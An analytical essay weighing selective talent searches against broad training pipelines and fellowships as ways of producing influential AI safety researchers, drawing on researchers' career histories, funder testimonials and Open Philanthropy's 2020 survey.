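# Talent searches and broad training pipelines: what produced influential AI safety researchers

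## The two strategies and the programmes that represent them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Its donors fund research and capacity building, their term for bringing new people into the field and training them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave away more than $150 million through its capacity-building team in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a member of that team.

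The post lays out the usual argument for such grants, the "multiplier effect". Someone who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of his career will most likely do more good than if she had spent that time on research herself. This holds only if talented people are reasonably easy to persuade and her own research would not have been unusually valuable. The argument does not settle which people to recruit. A funder could pay for a summer camp that finds thirty exceptional teenagers, or for a course that teaches thousands of students and professionals, most of whom will never do research. Coefficient Giving has funded both kinds of programme, so the practical question for a funder like this is how much to spend on each.

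A talent search is a programme that spends most of its effort finding a small number of people whom its staff judge to have exceptional potential, and then supports them. An example would be a camp whose staff read a thousand applications to fill thirty places. A broad pipeline is a set of programmes that admits many people with little screening and selects among them at later stages. Its first stage might be an online course that takes almost anyone, and whose keenest graduates go on to compete for research posts.

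Open Philanthropy clearly stated the case for talent searches in 2016, when it recommended $304,000 over two years for the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It expected the camp to "expand the horizons of some students with extremely high potential", and it hoped that some of them would take an interest in the risks of advanced AI. It admitted that it could not easily assess the camp's impact to date, because the camp was only a few years old and its students were still at school, so it relied on the students' obvious talent and its high opinion of the instructors. The Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme that started in 2022, made a similar argument in its first call for applications, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Its organisers thought that many of the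 world's problems lack talented people to work on them, while "much of the world's talent is stuck in high school", busy with college admissions.

Supporters of broad training doubt that anyone can reliably spot such people in advance, so they think it's better to let many people try the subject and see who stays. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches online for free, tells applicants to its entry course, *AGI Strategy*, "We don't care about your CV. We care about what you'll do next."

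### Numbers, age and evidence

The terms "talent search" and "broad pipeline" each cover three separate features of a programme: how many people it admits, how old they are, and what evidence its staff use to choose them. A programme can resemble a talent search in one of these and a broad pipeline in another.

The programmes differ widely in size. SPARC takes roughly 30 students for ten days each summer. Its European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), says it usually has about 30 attendees and a dozen staff. An older Open Philanthropy grant page gives about 40 attendees and describes the camp as partly modelled on SPARC. The Atlas Fellowship ran five 11-day programmes for 111 fellows in 2022. BlueDot Impact has trained 12,000 people.

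University groups are student-run clubs that hold reading groups, talks and retreats on AI safety or effective altruism. Each one is much smaller than the groups' reputation as a mass channel would suggest. Harvard's group, AISST, received over a hundred applications a semester for its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, an eight-week reading group, and accepted around half, which is not many more people than attend SPARC. The breadth comes from the number of groups and their higher acceptance rates. Atlas, by comparison, accepted under 2% of applicants in 2022, based on the tutoring firm Lumiere Education's report of 128 fellows out of more than 7,000 applicants. Atlas's own count of fellows makes the rate lower still.

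The programmes recruit at different ages. SPARC and Atlas recruit in high school. ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19, and its sister camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning, accepts students up to 21, according to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*. The Harvard group mostly teaches people from first-year undergraduates to postdocs. BlueDot Impact aims its entry course at professionals who want to redirect their skills, people already heading for safety roles, and serious newcomers.

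Younger recruits have more of their careers left to redirect, but they have shorter records to judge and take longer to produce research. That delay matters more to people who expect very powerful AI soon. In the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader asked whether short timelines weaken the case for recruitment. The reply was that they do somewhat for high school students, but that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first contact. Another commenter added that high school students sometimes do this too.

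The programmes differ most in the evidence they use to admit students. Many SPARC students have done well in mathematics competitions, and three of the 2026 students had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. But olympiad results seem to be a common trait of those admitted more than a formal requirement, since the listings site Borderless describes an application with no required grades, test scores or recommendation letters. Atlas used a staged application built around reasoning questions. It also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student who was then admitted. When a reader worried that this would reward inflated praise, the organisers replied that nominations were meant to publicise the programme and played no part in admissions.

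In broad programmes, much of the selection happens before staff read anything. People self-select by hearing about a programme, deciding to apply and continuing to attend. For university groups, self-selection happens twice, because a group exists only where a student has already chosen to start one. *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026), an appeal for potential founders, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities, which leaves even gifted undergraduates at the other 63 with no group to join.

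| Programme | How many | Age or stage | Main evidence for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | About 30 a year | High school, usually the later years | Written application; often strong competition results |
| ESPR | About 30 a year | 16–19 | Signs of mathematical talent |
| Atlas Fellowship | 111 in 2022 | High school | Staged application with reasoning questions |
| MATS | About 120 in summer 2026 | Students to experienced professionals | Reasoning and skills tests, work tests, mentors' rankings |
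| University group (Harvard's AISST) | About 50 a semester | Mostly undergraduate to postdoctoral | Self-selection, then a light screen |
| BlueDot Impact | 12,000 in total | Mostly students and working adults | Self-selection, then a short application |

MATS is the hardest programme to assign to one strategy. It is a research fellowship, a programme of weeks or months in which selected people do AI safety research under a mentor. It screens applicants heavily. Applicants for the winter 2027 cohort wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced on the empirical track faced assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding task of three to five hours. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews and work tests, which are short samples of the job. According to an internal analysis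 by MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18 applicants.

MATS screens applicants like a talent search, but it trains them on a much larger scale than any camp for teenagers. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a move to three cohorts a year, open to people "from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages". Rejected applicants can try again, and MATS routinely admits people who have applied several times. It also puts a great deal of effort into fellows after they arrive, through mentors, stipends, housing and computing budgets. It is also a late stage of the broad pipeline, since people who began in open courses and university groups compete for its places. Counting its alumni as evidence for either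 strategy would prejudge the comparison, so it makes more sense to treat research fellowships as a separate category.

The broad programmes also do some searching for talent. BlueDot Impact promises that staff on *Technical AI Safety*, its 30-hour course for people with some technical background, will "actively scout for high-potential participants" and introduce them to hiring managers. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* describes the group's introductory courses as valuable chiefly for finding talented, dedicated members. A funder of broad training may therefore also be funding a talent search, one that starts later than a dedicated search and has more evidence about the candidates.

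### Hit rate and yield

Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes an argument among BlueDot's staff about whether their admissions policy should aim for "everyone good can take the course" or "only good people on the course". In practice, a shortage of discussion leaders had capped the number of places, so the staff had rarely been free to choose between these aims. The two aims conflict, and each requires a different measure of success.

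A programme's hit rate is the share of its participants who later become influential, and its yield is the number who do. If a hypothetical camp admits 30 teenagers and 3 become influential, its hit rate is 10% and its yield is 3. If an open course admits 2,000 people and 20 become influential, its hit rate is 1% and its yield is 20. Someone who reports only one of these measures can therefore make either programme look far better than the other.

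Which figure matters depends on what is scarce. A senior researcher with room for two students cares about the hit rate, because each weak match uses up half her capacity. A donor who wants more good people in the field cares about the yield and its cost. For the donor, the 1,980 people who didn't go on to work in the field count against the course only if teaching them was expensive.

A course can also raise its hit rate by being more selective, without improving its teaching. Suppose the staff cut admissions from 2,000 to 500 and their screen keeps 12 of the 20 people who would go on to be influential. The hit rate rises from 1% to 2.4%, but the yield falls from 20 to 12. The size of the drop depends entirely on how accurately the staff can choose.

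The Georgia Tech group put its own version of this in statistical language in an earlier report, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, where the organisers call their introductory course "high recall and low precision". Precision is the share of the people admitted who turn out to be the ones the organisers wanted, which is the hit rate under another name. Recall is the share of all such people, admitted or not, whom the programme reached. Yield is only the top half of that second fraction. The bottom half, the number of potential AI safety researchers on a campus or in a country, is something nobody has a list of. (The organisers were looking for engaged club members, a much lower bar than influence.)

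Defenders of talent searches can reasonably object that these counts treat every influential person as equal. If one of the camp's three goes on to open up a whole line of research, that person may matter more than the course's twenty. The case for talent searches depends on both influence being very unevenly spread and the most influential people being recognisable early.

Neither yardstick measures what a programme caused. The selection effect is the part of participants' success that comes from who was admitted. If a camp takes only olympiad medallists and they later write excellent papers, much of that excellence comes from ability they had before the camp. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants achieved and what they would have achieved without the programme. If a student joins a safety team at 24 because of a camp, and would otherwise have joined at 27,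 the camp's effect is three extra years of safety work rather than the whole career.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose 18 of the course's 20 influential graduates were already on their way into the field and took the course to fill in some background, while all 3 of the camp's influential alumni had been heading for trading firms before they attended. The course then changed 2 careers and the camp changed 3. The attendance lists would look the same in the opposite case. They can also count one person twice, since someone who goes to a camp at 17 and takes an open course at 20 counts towards the yield of both.

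### What counts as influence

All of these calculations need a rule for who counts as influential. An influential researcher here means someone whose work, organisation or leadership visibly changed what others in AI safety do. The rule for applying this definition has to be set before anyone looks at how each person entered the field. Otherwise, a funder who likes summer camps will tend to think of the impressive people she met through them.

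"Influential" could be defined by several measures, which pick out different people. Citations are easy to count, but they favour published research in busy areas. Someone who founds an organisation can change what dozens of people work on without writing a paper. A team leader inside an AI company may steer much research that carries other people's names or stays unpublished. An official who gets a testing requirement into law might not appear in any academic database.

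Programmes tend to report whichever outcomes they can count. MATS's autumn 2026 announcement lists publications, citations, the share of alumni who work in AI safety and the number of initiatives alumni have founded. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of MATS's internal analysis, uses papers because they are the most distant outcome its analysts can measure, and warns that publication is "a narrow outcome". SPARC mentions alumni who founded companies with high valuations and published notable research. Either would be a success for a camp that wants ambitious graduates, but neither has to involve AI safety.

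People also disagree about the more basic question of what advances the field. One commenter on the capacity-building post held that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake and what they might do about it. If that is right, citation counts measure only a small part of a person's impact. Another commenter answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research find fewer mentors and fewer openings, which would mean that research ability matters even for people whose eventual influence comes from other work.

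The choice of measure alone can decide which programme looks better. Suppose the camp's three influential alumni all founded organisations, while two of the course's twenty did so and the other eighteen run policy teams in government. If a funder counts founders, the camp leads three to two, with 30 students to the course's 2,000, but the course leads eighteen to zero if the funder counts policy leaders.

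## Career histories of influential researchers

A natural way to compare talent searches with broad pipelines is to start from people who did shape the field and trace how each of them got into it. A simple rule for picking them in advance admits anyone who has founded an organisation that does AI safety research, led a safety team at a major AI company, or been lead author of work that opened up a research area. A person's age, university, prizes and courses play no part in it. These fifteen people all qualify:

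- Founders and co-founders: Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), Beth Barnes (METR), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Jacob Steinhardt (Transluce), Owain Evans (Truthful AI), Stuart Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI) and Yoshua Bengio (LawZero).
- Team leads: Jan Leike (OpenAI), Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda (both Google DeepMind).
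- Lead authors: Chris Olah (mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned), Evan Hubinger (inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model really pursues the goal its developers trained it for) and Ryan Greenblatt (AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm).

Some of these researchers qualify as influential for more than one reason. Christiano also ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). Leike is included because of the team he co-led at OpenAI, which is the subject of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Towards Data Science's *The Inner Alignment Problem* credits Hubinger with leading the effort that made inner alignment a recognised category of risk in 2019.

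Many other people would pass the same tests. These fifteen are familiar names rather than a random sample, and the table covers only nine of them. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook before founding a safety organisation, and Bengio shared a Turing Award before founding his. Their careers can't be credited to any student programme, and a tally of the nine would miss the route they took, as eminent professors who changed subject.

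A blank cell in the table means the information is missing, not that the answer is "none". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety research groups. EA Global is the main conference of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

| Person | Entry | Background | Honours | Programmes | Influences the person stresses |
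|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Well before 2018 | Maths, MIT; computer science PhD, Berkeley | US team, 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad | | Reasoning about what shapes the long-run future |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2011 | MIT; machine learning PhD, Stanford | Hertz Fellowship, 2012 | Summer maths research programme | Arguments about AI's benefits and risks |
| Jan Leike | About 2012 | Maths and computer science, Freiburg; machine learning PhD, Australian National University | | | Reading online |
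| Chris Olah | About 2013 (machine learning) | No degree | Thiel Fellowship, 2012 | Seminar series on neural networks | Curiosity about how neural networks work; a mentor |
| Evan Hubinger | About 2017 | Maths and computer science, Harvey Mudd | | Effective altruism club; EA Global; MIRI internship and summer programme | Meeting MIRI staff; a paper begun at the summer programme |
| Buck Shlegeris | | Software engineering | | Month-long trial at OpenAI | |
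| Neel Nanda | 2020 | Undergraduate degree, Cambridge | | ESPR; effective altruism group; careers call; three internships | The careers call; the year of internships |
| Ryan Greenblatt | By December 2021 | Applied maths and computer science, Brown | | | |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 2022 | Cognitive science and computer science; machine learning master's; paused PhD | | MATS | People already worried about AI; personal grants; MATS |

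### Readers and prizewinners

The earliest entrants mostly say they came to the field through reading and thinking. Leike was doing a master's degree around 2012 and wondering what to do with his career. In Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says he got into the area by "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He then found the work of Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideal general-purpose agent, and went to Australia to do a PhD with him. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he then spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind.

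In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes reasoning his way towards AI from a utilitarian view on which more people matter more. Future populations could be very large, so he asked what might permanently change the course of civilisation. His two answers were that everyone could die and that control could pass to entities with different values, which he thought would most likely happen through AI.

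Steinhardt planned to become a maths professor. He told Imbue in *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* that he spent his first university summer on a research programme for maths students, where he enjoyed the work but found it unsatisfying. Many of the other students were more socially conscious than he was, which got him thinking about his own place in society. He then tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. By 2011 he had read arguments that AI could be very dangerous and arguments that it could be one of the best technologies ever. He wasn't sure what to think, but it seemed important to find out, so he chose a PhD in machine learning.

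Writing is one of the broadest recruitment channels, because nobody screens the readers. It seems to have drawn Leike and Steinhardt into AI safety with hardly any help from a programme. But both were already strong students looking for something worthwhile to do, and most people who read the same essays presumably did not enter the field.

Several of the early entrants had also done well in talent searches unrelated to AI safety. Christiano was one of the six students on the 2008 US olympiad team, according to IEET's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In 2012, Steinhardt won a fellowship for graduate students in science and engineering, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. He had already settled on machine learning, so the award did not change his direction.

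Olah is the best case for a general talent search. He had left university to support an acquaintance who was on trial and was later acquitted. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which at the time gave $100,000 to people under 20 to pursue ambitious projects instead of studying. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, another interview with Wiblin, he says that the money mattered less than the approval. The adults in his life had not been supportive, but "totally came around" once he won.

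Olah spent roughly the first year of the fellowship on 3D printing rather than AI, building free design software that he hoped would help to end scarcity. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky told him that the project didn't seem valuable but looked like a good way to develop skills, which annoyed Olah, though he came to agree some years later. Then his main collaborator dropped out. Around the same time, Michael Nielsen, a writer he knew in Toronto, was running a seminar series to practise material for a textbook on neural networks. Olah attended and was hooked because nobody knew what was going on inside these systems. Nielsen treated him like a graduate student for six months or a year, and a talk at Google led to an internship that lasted two years.

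So a search for general talent helped produce one of the most influential people in the field. It gave him time and permission, and he found his subject through the seminar and the mentor. His account doesn't show whether he would have found neural networks without the fellowship. He might have gone back to university and found them there, or he might have missed the seminar.

These cases are not a sound basis for a hit rate. Christiano had five teammates in 2008, and both fellowships choose new winners every year, most of whom have nothing to do with AI safety. Olympiads, universities and general fellowships already find many very able young people, and other donors pay for them. The cases suggest that an AI safety donor can add the introduction to the subject, which may cost no more than a seminar.

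### Four routes through several programmes

By the time Hubinger reached university, there were more groups and programmes to join. He had been reading the rationality site LessWrong since around the end of high school, and had written a programming language, Coconut, that other people used. In Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he says he started running Harvey Mudd College's effective altruism club about halfway through his degree. Running the club led him to EA Global, where he met MIRI staff, who invited him to a programming internship. During the internship he went to MIRI's summer fellows programme, where he and several other participants began *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on inner alignment. The paper led to conversations with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship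 at OpenAI.

Hubinger needed some version of both a broad programme, in his case a student club, and a narrow one, a research summer with MIRI. MIRI found him partly because he was running the club.

The same pattern recurs in testimonials that Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving published in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She asked people she thought were doing high-impact work how they had got there and what had mattered most. Nanda wrote his own answer. The others are summaries by the AI model Claude, each followed by quotations from the person. Three of the stories follow.

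Nanda was 14 when he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a European summer camp, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and made friends in the community. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group and began to feel that he should perhaps act on its ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague".

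In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him that he was being a perfectionist and didn't need to be sure he wanted to work on AI safety for the rest of his life before finding out more. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't got round to contacting.

He graduated in 2020, when the pandemic made a master's degree unappealing, and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he set aside a year for AI safety internships. The first, on theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, had no impact by his account. The second, at DeepMind, didn't have much impact either, but he learned what the career was like and gained real skills. The third, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was remote, eight time zones away and a poor fit. Anthropic then offered him a job. Olah became his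 mentor there, and he discovered that he was well suited to mechanistic interpretability.

ESPR could fairly list Nanda as a success, since he is the sort of student talent searches are meant to find and the camp reached him well before he chose a career. But he had discovered the ideas three years before the camp, and three years after it he nearly became a trader. The careers call and the internships are more likely explanations for why he didn't go into finance.

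Hobbhahn's path to AI safety began in his first week at university in 2015, when someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. To prepare for safety work, he took degrees in cognitive science and computer science in parallel, then took a master's and started a PhD in machine learning. In 2022 a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small philanthropic fund, let him begin research on the side. He says the grant mattered a great deal because he had worried about whether the work was financially responsible, and having someone willing to bet money on him removed his excuses.

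Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD to join MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them. He has said that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he met founding members there. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, was among the people who encouraged him to start Apollo.

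Hobbhahn had been preparing to work on AI safety for seven years before he joined MATS, so the program did not recruit him to the field. It seems to have turned him from a committed researcher into a founder. If a survey asked only how people first heard of AI safety, his answer would credit the person who gave him the book that introduced him to it, not MATS.

Gabriel Wu is a member of technical staff at OpenAI. That role alone doesn't meet any of the three tests for influence, but his history shows how selection can work inside an open group. As a first-year student at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks. He joined them and attended a long workshop in California. The following winter he did REMIX, an interpretability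 bootcamp, which led to an internship at Redwood Research the next summer. He later ran the Harvard group, worked with the Alignment Research Center and applied to AI companies.

Wu says the older students mattered most. They had noticed him and kept reminding him to apply for things, and "it really felt like they believed in me". Those students were scouting for talent, and they based their judgment of him on a year of shared dinners.

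### Mentors, organisers and credit

These researchers often played a part in one another's careers. Christiano took on Hubinger at OpenAI and gave Shlegeris, who had left a software job to study machine learning, a month-long trial there. Hubinger later mentored Hobbhahn. Nanda's mentor was Olah, who had earlier worked with 3D printers. Without him, Nanda might have chosen a different subject.

Mentorship complicates the comparison between the two strategies. A research fellowship can't take on more people than its mentors can supervise, and someone has to find those mentors. If a talent search produces one good mentor, who then trains ten people from open courses, the courses' records will show ten successes and the search's will show one. The reverse also happens. Hubinger entered the field through a college club and later mentored a founder who now runs a laboratory.

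Many of these people also ran programmes. Steinhardt notes on his Stanford page that he coached for the USA Computing Olympiad and taught at SPARC. Hubinger and Wu led student groups, as did Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS. Kidd helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD. When asked to rank what mattered most, he put that group first, partly because it taught him to manage projects. Group leaders are more committed than ordinary members to begin with, so it's hard to say how much the experience added. But a funder who tracks only a club's ordinary members will miss any effect on its leaders.

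Kidd's career also shows the risk of relying on a single selection decision. Before he joined the MATS pilot, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, both rejected his applications. A search that ended with either rejection would have lost him. He still counts the Center on Long-Term Risk application among his main influences because he learned so much from preparing it.

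When several programmes reach the same person, their effects don't add up. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of discovering AI safety through a book and, independently, a 50% chance of discovering it through a club. With both available, her chance is 75%. The club adds only 25 percentage points because half of the students who would discover AI safety through it would also have done so through the book. Books, camps and clubs can substitute for one another in this way, and Nanda encountered all three before he chose a career.

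When a career depends on several stages in sequence, more than one programme can claim full credit for the same person. Suppose the stages are first contact, a research placement and a job, and half of the people at each stage get through, so that one in eight reaches the end. Raising the pass rate at any one stage from a half to three quarters increases the final number by 50%. If each programme counts every alumnus who would have failed without it, a person who needed all three stages is counted as a whole career in three annual reports, and the total for such people is three times the real number.

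The question of which programme produced a researcher therefore often has no good answer. Funders would learn more by asking which stage loses the most people who could have gone on. Nanda was most at risk of leaving the path at graduation, when he had a trading job on offer, and Hobbhahn when he faced giving up a secure PhD for independent research. A better camp or a bigger reading group would have done little to help at either point.

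### The period in which people entered

Christiano and Steinhardt helped to found SPARC in 2012, according to *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018). Both had left high school by then, so they could not have attended the camp as students. Someone who checked a list of influential researchers against SPARC's attendance lists would count both as people the programme missed.

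MATS ran its pilot around the end of 2021. Seven of the nine people in the table had already begun safety work or machine learning research by then, and Greenblatt joined Redwood Research that December, according to Redwood. Only Hobbhahn clearly started after MATS existed, and he attended it. The share who attended MATS is therefore one in nine if we count everyone, but one in one if we count only people who could have attended. Neither figure is strong evidence, but the difference between them shows that counting everyone together can be very misleading.

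A fair comparison would use people who entered the field at about the same time and at similar ages, so that they had the same programmes to choose from. Someone who left school in 2010 could read LessWrong but couldn't have gone to SPARC, while a 2017 school leaver could have gone to a summer camp and then joined a university group, but could not have joined MATS until after a three- or four-year degree. The table has two or three people per period, far too few for this comparison.

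Timing also affects influence itself. Olah points out that machine learning was a much smaller field when he started, which made it easier to get into. An early entrant could open a research area that an equally gifted person arriving ten years later would have found crowded. The difference in their influence would not be entirely due to how they were recruited.

Recent entrants, such as the Atlas Fellowship's first high school students from 2022, have hardly had time to found an organisation or lead a team. Most of those students are still at university or just out of it, so their absence from a list like this one is almost no evidence of whether Atlas chose well.

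The channels have also changed. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas now they more often encounter it directly. She advises against assuming that the specific programmes in her testimonials still work as well as they did, but she expects the same broad kinds of programme to remain effective. Nanda's route, for example, reflects the conditions of 2016 to 2020, so a donor who copied it step by step might not get the same results now.

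### Who chose the testimonials

Bergal's job is to fund capacity building, and her post tries to persuade more people to do it. She acknowledges that the testimonials are "obviously to some extent cherry-picked by me". She chose people who had started fairly recently and whose work she considered impactful. Two of the nine, Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer, work at Coefficient Giving itself.

Stories chosen in this way can show that a route is possible, but not how common it is or how often it fails. The collection includes only people who ended up in the field, so it leaves out anyone who went to ESPR and then took a job at Jane Street, or who spent a year in a university reading group and then chose an unrelated career. Her team's larger surveys, from 2020 and 2023, help show how common each route is, but not how often it fails.

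Coefficient Giving funds both strategies, so the bias probably favours programmes in general more than it favours one strategy over the other. Seven of the nine describe taking part in an effective altruism or AI safety community at university, while only Nanda mentions attending a talent camp as a teenager. At least four went to small workshops in 2022 for people who might work on catastrophic risks. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, said the resources spent on each participant at one of them were "kind of absurd", and that he took this as a sign that the subject was worth his time. These workshops were also a kind of talent search, but for adults, and the organisers could invite people they had already met through groups and friends.

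Some influences were almost accidental. Nadeau called his workshop invitation "extremely random". Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. If chance meetings matter that much, it helps to give many promising people opportunities for them, which favours broad pipelines. But people also remember a striking conversation better than the two years of meetings that led to it.

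Three of the nine, Nadeau, Kaufman and Wu, entered the field at Harvard, and others did so at Cambridge and Oxford. The groups at these universities were open to almost any student who turned up, but the students had already passed some of the most selective admissions in the world. The groups' success is therefore partly due to the universities' own talent searches. Harvard's example doesn't establish that a reading group with the same syllabus would do as well at a less selective university, but it might, and Kidd's experience in Queensland is a small piece of evidence that it can.

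## Surveys that ask people what brought them into the field

Before Bergal collected her testimonials, her team at what was then Open Philanthropy asked a few hundred people similar questions, in 2020 and again in 2023. That gave the team enough answers to count how often people credited a summer camp, a university group or a book. The counts depend heavily on whom the team asked and how it worded the questions.

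### Who answered in 2020

In 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey, and 217 did. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran it, found most of the invitees through well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. The advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to be unusually good for humanity's long-term future. As a rough bar, an adviser should have been willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being permanently shut out of the field. Rose and Zabel asked for people the advisers had become aware of since mid-2017, because they wanted fairly recent evidence. Each respondent received $200 for a questionnaire that Rose thinks took about three hours.

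The respondents are not quite a sample of influential AI safety researchers. The advisers picked them for their promise, and many had accomplished little so far. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorts them by the work they seemed likely to do, with categories for AI policy, community building and research into which global problems matter most, as well as technical AI work. A large group had no clear plan, partly because the respondents were fairly young.

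Open Philanthropy thought some careers in this selected group would matter far more than others, so it gave each person a numerical weight. Two people with a weight of 50 together count as much as one person with a weight of 100. One adviser weighted all 217 people using their career details and colleagues' comments, others changed the weights they disagreed with, and the team averaged the results. Most people ended up below 100, while a few had much larger weights. Rose stresses that the weights were guesses, and people with longer records tended to get higher ones.

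### Four ways of counting

Rose measured influence in four ways:

- Top factors: respondents thought back over their lives since their early teens and named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They could name anything, including a parent or a personality trait.
- Free-text mentions: Rose counted how many respondents brought up an influence anywhere in their open answers to those questions.
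- Impact points: respondents rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places from a list. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could give the top rating to at most three items.
- Top influences: respondents picked the three items from the list that had helped them most.

The choice of measure matters when comparing a small intensive programme with a large light one. Suppose a camp helped 5 respondents a lot and a website helped 50 slightly. Both earn 50 impact points, but all five camp respondents might list the camp as a top factor while nobody lists the website. Anyone who distrusts memories of small effects will prefer to count only the large ones, which tends to favour the camp.

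Open Philanthropy recommends giving the four measures about equal weight, since each has flaws and there is no clear way to rank them.

### A flatter spread than the funder expected

Before the survey, the team thought a small number of community-building efforts might have been more than 100 times as influential as the others. The results looked more even than that. The highest-scoring items on the list of 34 received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and no item received more than 10% of the total.

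Because the benefits were spread more evenly across efforts, it is more reasonable to fund several kinds of programme at once. If a handful had done nearly all the good, a funder could look for those and drop the rest.

Some of the flatness may come from the method. Rose and Zabel listed things they already expected to matter, which leaves out obscure projects that may have helped almost nobody. The scale also caps each person's answer. Someone whose career a camp transformed can give it only ten times as many points as someone who found it mildly useful, even if it helped them a thousand times as much. The totals ignore size and cost. A camp for 30 teenagers and a website with a million readers could earn the same score, though their effects per person would be very different.

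The weights bear more directly on the case for talent searches. If selective camps had found most of the highest-weighted respondents, while student groups and websites had mainly brought in the others, applying the weights would have sharply raised the camps' share of the credit. Rose found that the weighted and unweighted results differed only moderately. Efforts that had helped many respondents had generally also helped a large share of those with the highest weights. His main exception is OpenAI, whose employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. That may reflect where promising people worked in 2020, but it doesn't show how to find them.

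Broad programmes did seem to reach the people whom the advisers rated most highly. This is probably the survey's best evidence for such programmes, but it isn't decisive. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, so a small camp could have gained a lot from the weighting and still not appear. The advisers had also already judged everyone surveyed to be promising, so the survey only compares promising people with very promising ones.

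Open Philanthropy's public report left out its figures for dollars spent per weighted impact point, which favour a talent search. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, reproduced the table in a 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The talent search, SPARC, cost about $9 a point, compared with $46 for LessWrong and $88 for 80,000 Hours. By that measure, a dollar spent on SPARC bought nearly ten times as much influence as one spent on 80,000 Hours.

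SPARC relied mostly on volunteers, though, and the table leaves out the value of their time, which could be large for a camp where researchers such as Steinhardt taught. The table also doesn't show how many respondents credited SPARC, so a few people with very high weights could have produced the result. It has only five entries, partly because Open Philanthropy included organisations whose budgets were easy to obtain, and Lightcone removed a sixth entry at that organisation's request. I would still count the result in SPARC's favour, but not as a reliable tenfold advantage.

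### Groups, universities and age

When asked for the four most important factors in their lives, respondents named effective altruism groups far more often than anything else on the list of 34. This is a little surprising because the question does not capture small effects, so a channel that influenced many people slightly should do badly on it. But Open Philanthropy notes that a fair number of these respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some thought this was how it had affected them. Their answers are evidence for the value of leading a group, which few members do.

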